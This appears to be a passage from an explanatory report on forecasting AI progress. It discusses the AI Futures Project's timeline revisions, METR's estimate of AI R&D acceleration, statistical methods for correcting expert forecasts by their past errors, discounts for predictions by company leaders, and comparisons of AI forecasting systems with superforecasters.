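The AI Futures Project's forecasts combine trends with a model of how AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Todd reports the project's own estimate that, by the summer of 2026, events had moved at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in its *AI 2027* scenario. This comparison slightly understates the forecasters' accuracy, because the scenario described the course of events they thought most likely, and their median dates were later.

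The average also hides large errors in both directions, since the scenario was too slow on revenue and too fast on time horizons. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the scenario's line reached four hours at 80 percent reliability by the end of 2025. The measured record only reached about three hours in the spring of 2026.

The project's members have moved their forecasts both later and earlier. *AI 2027* described AI taking over AI research in 2027. By August 2026, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expects the fastest progress, gave only an even chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In November the whole team returned to 2027 as the likely date, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

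The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, so the doubling was relative to the already faster trend that began in 2024.

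Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned this less than a 4 percent chance. If METR's estimate is right, a group known for predicting very fast progress still predicted too little.

They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways, including these:

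| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Run the full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

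The dates agree fairly well, but they rest on much of the same evidence about one company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The last method has a further weakness because it keeps only runs that had been very unlikely under the model. If the model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, those runs may match November's figure for the wrong reasons. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later. They are still investigating why their model missed the acceleration.

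### Milestones with no measured trend

Many milestones have no trend to extrapolate. Before September 2026, AI had solved no Millennium problems, so extending that record would have predicted no solutions. FrontierMath scores were rising quickly, but extrapolating them couldn't show how soon AI would solve open problems, so forecasters had to judge how the two were related. Todd gave a 7 percent chance of a solution by the end of 2027, partly because there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights.

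*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method for forecasting energy costs that combines expert judgment with historical data. Sievert and colleagues ask experts to rate how complex a new technology's design is and how much each installation has to be customized, rather than to predict its cost. They then look up how quickly costs fell for older technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped 83 to 100 percent with actual costs. AI forecasters could similarly ask experts which measured tasks a milestone most resembles, then take the rate of progress from the data on those tasks.

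## Adjusting new forecasts by past errors

Unlike trend extrapolation, recalibration uses experts' forecasts, but it adjusts them by the errors in earlier ones, just as someone whose watch is always five minutes slow adds five minutes. It is the only proposed remedy aimed directly at bias that experts share, and it requires the error to stay about the same from one round of forecasts to the next.

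Forecasters in other fields already adjust new forecasts by past errors. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives calibrated versions of experts' political forecasts alongside the raw medians. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winners of its tournaments for AI forecasting programs adjust their probabilities afterward and keep them between a minimum and a maximum.

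### Correcting dates and scores

For a date, the simplest correction multiplies the new forecast wait $w$ by the ratio of actual to forecast wait in the past:

$$w' = R\,w, \qquad R = \frac{\text{actual wait}}{\text{forecast wait}}$$

In 2022 the median domain expert expected AI to win Olympiad gold in about eight years, and it took about three, so $R$ is 0.38. In spring 2026 LEAP's median expert gave AI an even chance of completing eight-hour software tasks at an 80 percent success rate by 2030. From May 2026 to the end of 2030 is 4.65 years. Multiplying by 0.38 gives about one year and nine months, so the corrected date is early 2028.

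For a benchmark score, the analyst can add the average past error in log-odds:

$$\ell' = \ell + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} - \ln\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-odds of the new forecast, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the forecast and the result on past question $i$. Using log-odds keeps the corrected score below 100 percent. Hypermind's errors for June 2022, in log-odds, were 1.94 on MATH, 0.44 on MMLU, 0.12 on the video benchmark and −0.18 on altered pictures, an average of 0.58. Adding this average to the log-odds of a new forecast raises 40 percent to 54 percent, and 88 percent to 93 percent.

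### A ratio from one famous miss

The date of early 2028 depends entirely on the choice of the Olympiad. Four milestones from the 2016 researcher survey give very different answers.

| Earlier milestone | Forecast wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Ratio | Corrected date for eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam-level mathematics | 34 | 9 | 0.26 | Summer 2027 |
| Olympiad gold (2022 tournament) | 8 | 3 | 0.38 | Early 2028 |
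| High-school history essay | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | Early 2029 |
| 5-kilometer race | 11.8 | 9.8 | 0.83 | Early 2030 |
| Folding laundry | 5.6 | More than 10.5 | More than 1.9 | 2035 or later |

People remember the Olympiad forecast because it was so far off. Anyone who bases a correction on a past error because it is memorable will make a large correction, even if forecasters are right on average.

A fairer estimate uses every question in a set, including those still open. Suppose a milestone with a median wait of $m_i$ years has the same chance of arriving each year, which makes its rate of arrival $\ln 2/m_i$. If milestones really arrive at $k$ times the forecast rate, the best estimate of $k$ is

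$$\hat k = \frac{D}{\sum_i t_i\,\ln 2 / m_i}$$

where $D$ is the number that have arrived and $t_i$ is the time from the forecast to the arrival, or to today if the question is open. The bottom line is in effect the number of arrivals the forecasts implied. The ratio for correcting waits is then $R = 1/\hat k$.

For example, three of six tasks from the 2016 survey have arrived: essays, Putnam mathematics and the race. Laundry and LEGO have not, and Angry Birds was still open after seven years, although its median forecast was three. The forecasts implied about five arrivals, so $R$ is 1.65 and the correction makes new forecasts later. Using only the three tasks that arrived would give an average ratio of 0.57 and make new forecasts much earlier.

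Those six aren't a representative sample either, because most of them involve robots or games. On the full list of 32, Levermore's counts give a ratio near 1, but the counts are so uncertain that the true ratio could be less than half that or more than double it. The 2016 survey therefore gives little support for any general correction.

### How many independent cases?

Even with exact counts, a ratio estimated from a few arrivals is imprecise. With $D$ independent arrivals, the 95 percent range runs from the estimate divided by roughly $e^{1.96/\sqrt{D}}$ to the estimate multiplied by the same factor. For ten arrivals, that factor is 1.9.

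Related milestones make the range wider. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are quite correlated, perhaps because they reflect a single underlying capability. If every pair of results has correlation $r$, then $n$ results carry as much information about the average error as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. Ten results with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 3.6, and the factor rises from 1.9 to 2.8. At 0.5 they are worth fewer than two.

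Corrections to probabilities have the same problem. Prieto's analysis of the Metaculus tournament, which Open Philanthropy also published, has an appendix on an earlier set of AI questions from late 2019 and early 2020. Prieto fitted a curve to the 23 yes-or-no questions that had resolved, to estimate how much the forecasts' log-odds should be multiplied. The best fit roughly doubled them, which turns a forecast of 70 percent into 85. The uncertainty range ran from leaving them unchanged to multiplying them by almost seven, so the corrected forecast could be anything from 70 to 99.7 percent.

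### Correcting an error that has shrunk

Suppose forecasts are now too low by $b$, and the analyst raises them by $c$. The remaining error is $b-c$, and

$$(b-c)^2 < b^2 \quad\text{only if}\quad 0 < c < 2b$$

A correction improves forecasts only if it is less than twice their current bias. If forecasters have already removed more than half of an old bias themselves, correcting for all of it makes their forecasts worse than leaving them unadjusted.

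The AI Digest medians for 2025 allow a small test of this. The table shows them adjusted by Hypermind's 2022 errors, first using all four benchmarks and then only the two that tested language models.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Shifted by all four errors | Shifted by MATH and MMLU errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 54% | 69% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 73% | 83% | 72.6% |
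| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 93% | 96% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 74% | 84% | 82% |
| Average error (points) | 10.1 | 8.4 | 14.0 | |

The smaller shift made the forecasts slightly more accurate, and the larger one made them less accurate. An analyst would still have had good reason to choose the larger shift, because language models set the records on the 2025 benchmarks too. Half the larger shift would have given an average error of 8.5 points, about the same as the smaller shift. These four results are related and come from a different group of forecasters, so they can't show which correction is best in general. They do show how easily a sensible-looking correction can overshoot.

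Forecasters don't always learn enough, though. The Forecasting Research Institute compared LEAP panelists' views of AI's impact by 2040 with their views nine months earlier. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" rose from 38 to 53 percent. But only 15 percent of the experts and superforecasters had raised their forecasts by more than one level on the ten-level scale, and 11 percent had lowered them by more than one. Cotra's January forecast for 2026 already allowed for faster progress, but *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes how it looked too low by March. An analyst who dropped all corrections because the median forecasts for 2025 were good would probably have regretted it within months.

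A correction based on one kind of task can also be wrong for another. In 2022, researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a store employee in about five years. Multiplying those five years by 0.38 moves the forecast to mid-2024, and robots still can't do it.

The problem is larger for long forecasts. LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050 for when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, assuming this happens before 2100. Applying the Olympiad ratio would move that date to 2035, a change of 15 years based on one medal.

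### Promises from company leaders

Forecasts by the leaders of AI companies need to be lengthened instead. Todd's rule is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. Someone who wants a single figure could use the geometric mean, about 1.7, and read "six months" as about ten.

The rule's upper limit may partly reflect the length of Todd's review. The review covered 18 months of progress, so a promise that needed longer could not yet have come true.

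AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and counted one as correct, the Olympiad gold. The misses included three predictions for 2025: Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of the year. These misses are consistent with Todd's rule, which implies that many such deadlines will pass unmet. Testing the rule would require recording when each predicted event eventually happened, and even then five hand-picked predictions would be too few.

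Driverless cars test the rule over a longer period. Sergey Brin's five-year forecast took about eight years to come true, a ratio of 1.6, which fits the rule. Elon Musk predicted a million robotaxis within 20 months, but by April 2024, after three times that long, Tesla still had nothing close to a million. The rule may work for AI software in 2025 and 2026 because company leaders have seen models that nobody else has, whereas Brin and Musk had no such preview of cars driving safely in every city.

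### Training forecasters and showing them their errors

Forecasters could also correct themselves if someone taught them how or showed them their results. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) tested a course in probability and common biases, lasting less than an hour, over four years of geopolitical tournaments. People who took it had Brier scores 6 to 11 percent better than those who didn't, and practice also helped.

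Feedback can quickly improve people's probability estimates, but the improvement may not carry over to other tasks. In *Training for calibration* (1980), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people give 200 probabilities in each of 11 sessions and showed them detailed results after each session. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. People then did modestly better on several related tasks and no better on two others.

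AI researchers can't get that kind of feedback on ten-year forecasts. Those who predicted in 2016 when AI would write school essays waited six years to learn that their dates were too late, and few would have remembered their answers. LEAP's short-range questions suit this feedback better. The institute could show a random half of the panel their past errors and compare the two halves' forecasts on the next survey, which would also show whether feedback makes people overcorrect.

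Before adjusting forecasts for past errors, an analyst needs to know whether the forecasters have already done so. Teams in the 2022 tournament discussed the record of AI milestones arriving earlier than predicted. If forecasters raise their own forecasts for that reason and the analyst raises them again, the same error is corrected twice.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast world events about as well as skilled people. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares the two on questions drawn from prediction markets and on questions about data such as prices and conflict deaths. In 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead but that the trend pointed to parity in late 2026. They also mentioned a podcast in which the forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to take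 10 to 15 years to match top humans, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two.

The trend and Cowen were close. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A test comparing the accuracy of the best system, from Cassi AI, with that of the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. This means the test found no significant difference, but it doesn't prove they were equally accurate. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute has to extrapolate from them statistically to newer questions.

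Metaculus compares programs with people on the same current questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 2026 gap could easily be due to chance, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, notes that AI held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

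The claim of parity has critics. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects that some of ForecastBench's market questions can be answered with just a sports database or climate records. It also cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

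A system that copies human forecasts will also copy their shared bias. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that human and AI superforecasters alike have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, and OpenAI announced a solution in September. This is only one question, and some forecasters may have been thinking of how long the prize rules take to recognize a solution. Alexander adds that some experts don't think AI is a special problem for forecasters.

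No published study appears to have tested whether AI systems underestimate the speed of AI progress in particular. Testing today's systems on the 2022 questions wouldn't work, because their training data includes information about the results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calls this temporal leakage and warns that it takes many forms. A fair test would ask AI systems and human experts the same questions about future AI progress, along with questions on other subjects, and wait for the outcomes.

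### Using an expert forecast now

Someone who needs to use an expert forecast today could take the following steps, only some of which researchers have tested.

1. Read the resolution criteria and decide whether they match the thing you care about. Nobody has measured how much this helps, but LEAP's Millennium question shows how much can depend on it.
2. Find the latest measured result and compare it with the one the experts saw. This is also untested, but LEAP's starting figure for software tasks was out of date before the survey closed.
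3. Use the average or median of a whole panel, not one person's forecast. Researchers have tested this extensively, though it leaves shared bias in place.
4. Extrapolate the measured trend from the latest result, using more than one period to estimate the rate. This has done well on energy costs, but its record on AI is short. Going from May's record of 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours takes 1.4 doublings. At METR's doubling time of 129 days, which is for 50 percent success, that leads from May 2026 to about the end of October. Gaps in METR's recent measurements make it hard to say whether AI kept to that schedule.
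5. Estimate a correction from all comparable past questions, open ones included, and apply about half of it. For a ratio, this means taking the square root. Half of the Olympiad correction would be 0.61, which moves LEAP's date to early 2029. Except for the small check on the 2025 medians, nobody seems to have tested this on AI. Leave out past errors that came from an old starting figure if you have already fixed the starting figure, and don't use corrections from language or mathematics for robots.
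6. Compare the trend's date with the corrected expert date, and give a range that includes both. If they are more than two years apart, as they are here, look for the reason before settling on a middle date. There is no tested rule for how to combine them.
7. Write down a probability for each year, and score it only after that year has ended. Lehmann's simulations support waiting for the deadline, and the geopolitical tournaments suggest that practice improves accuracy.
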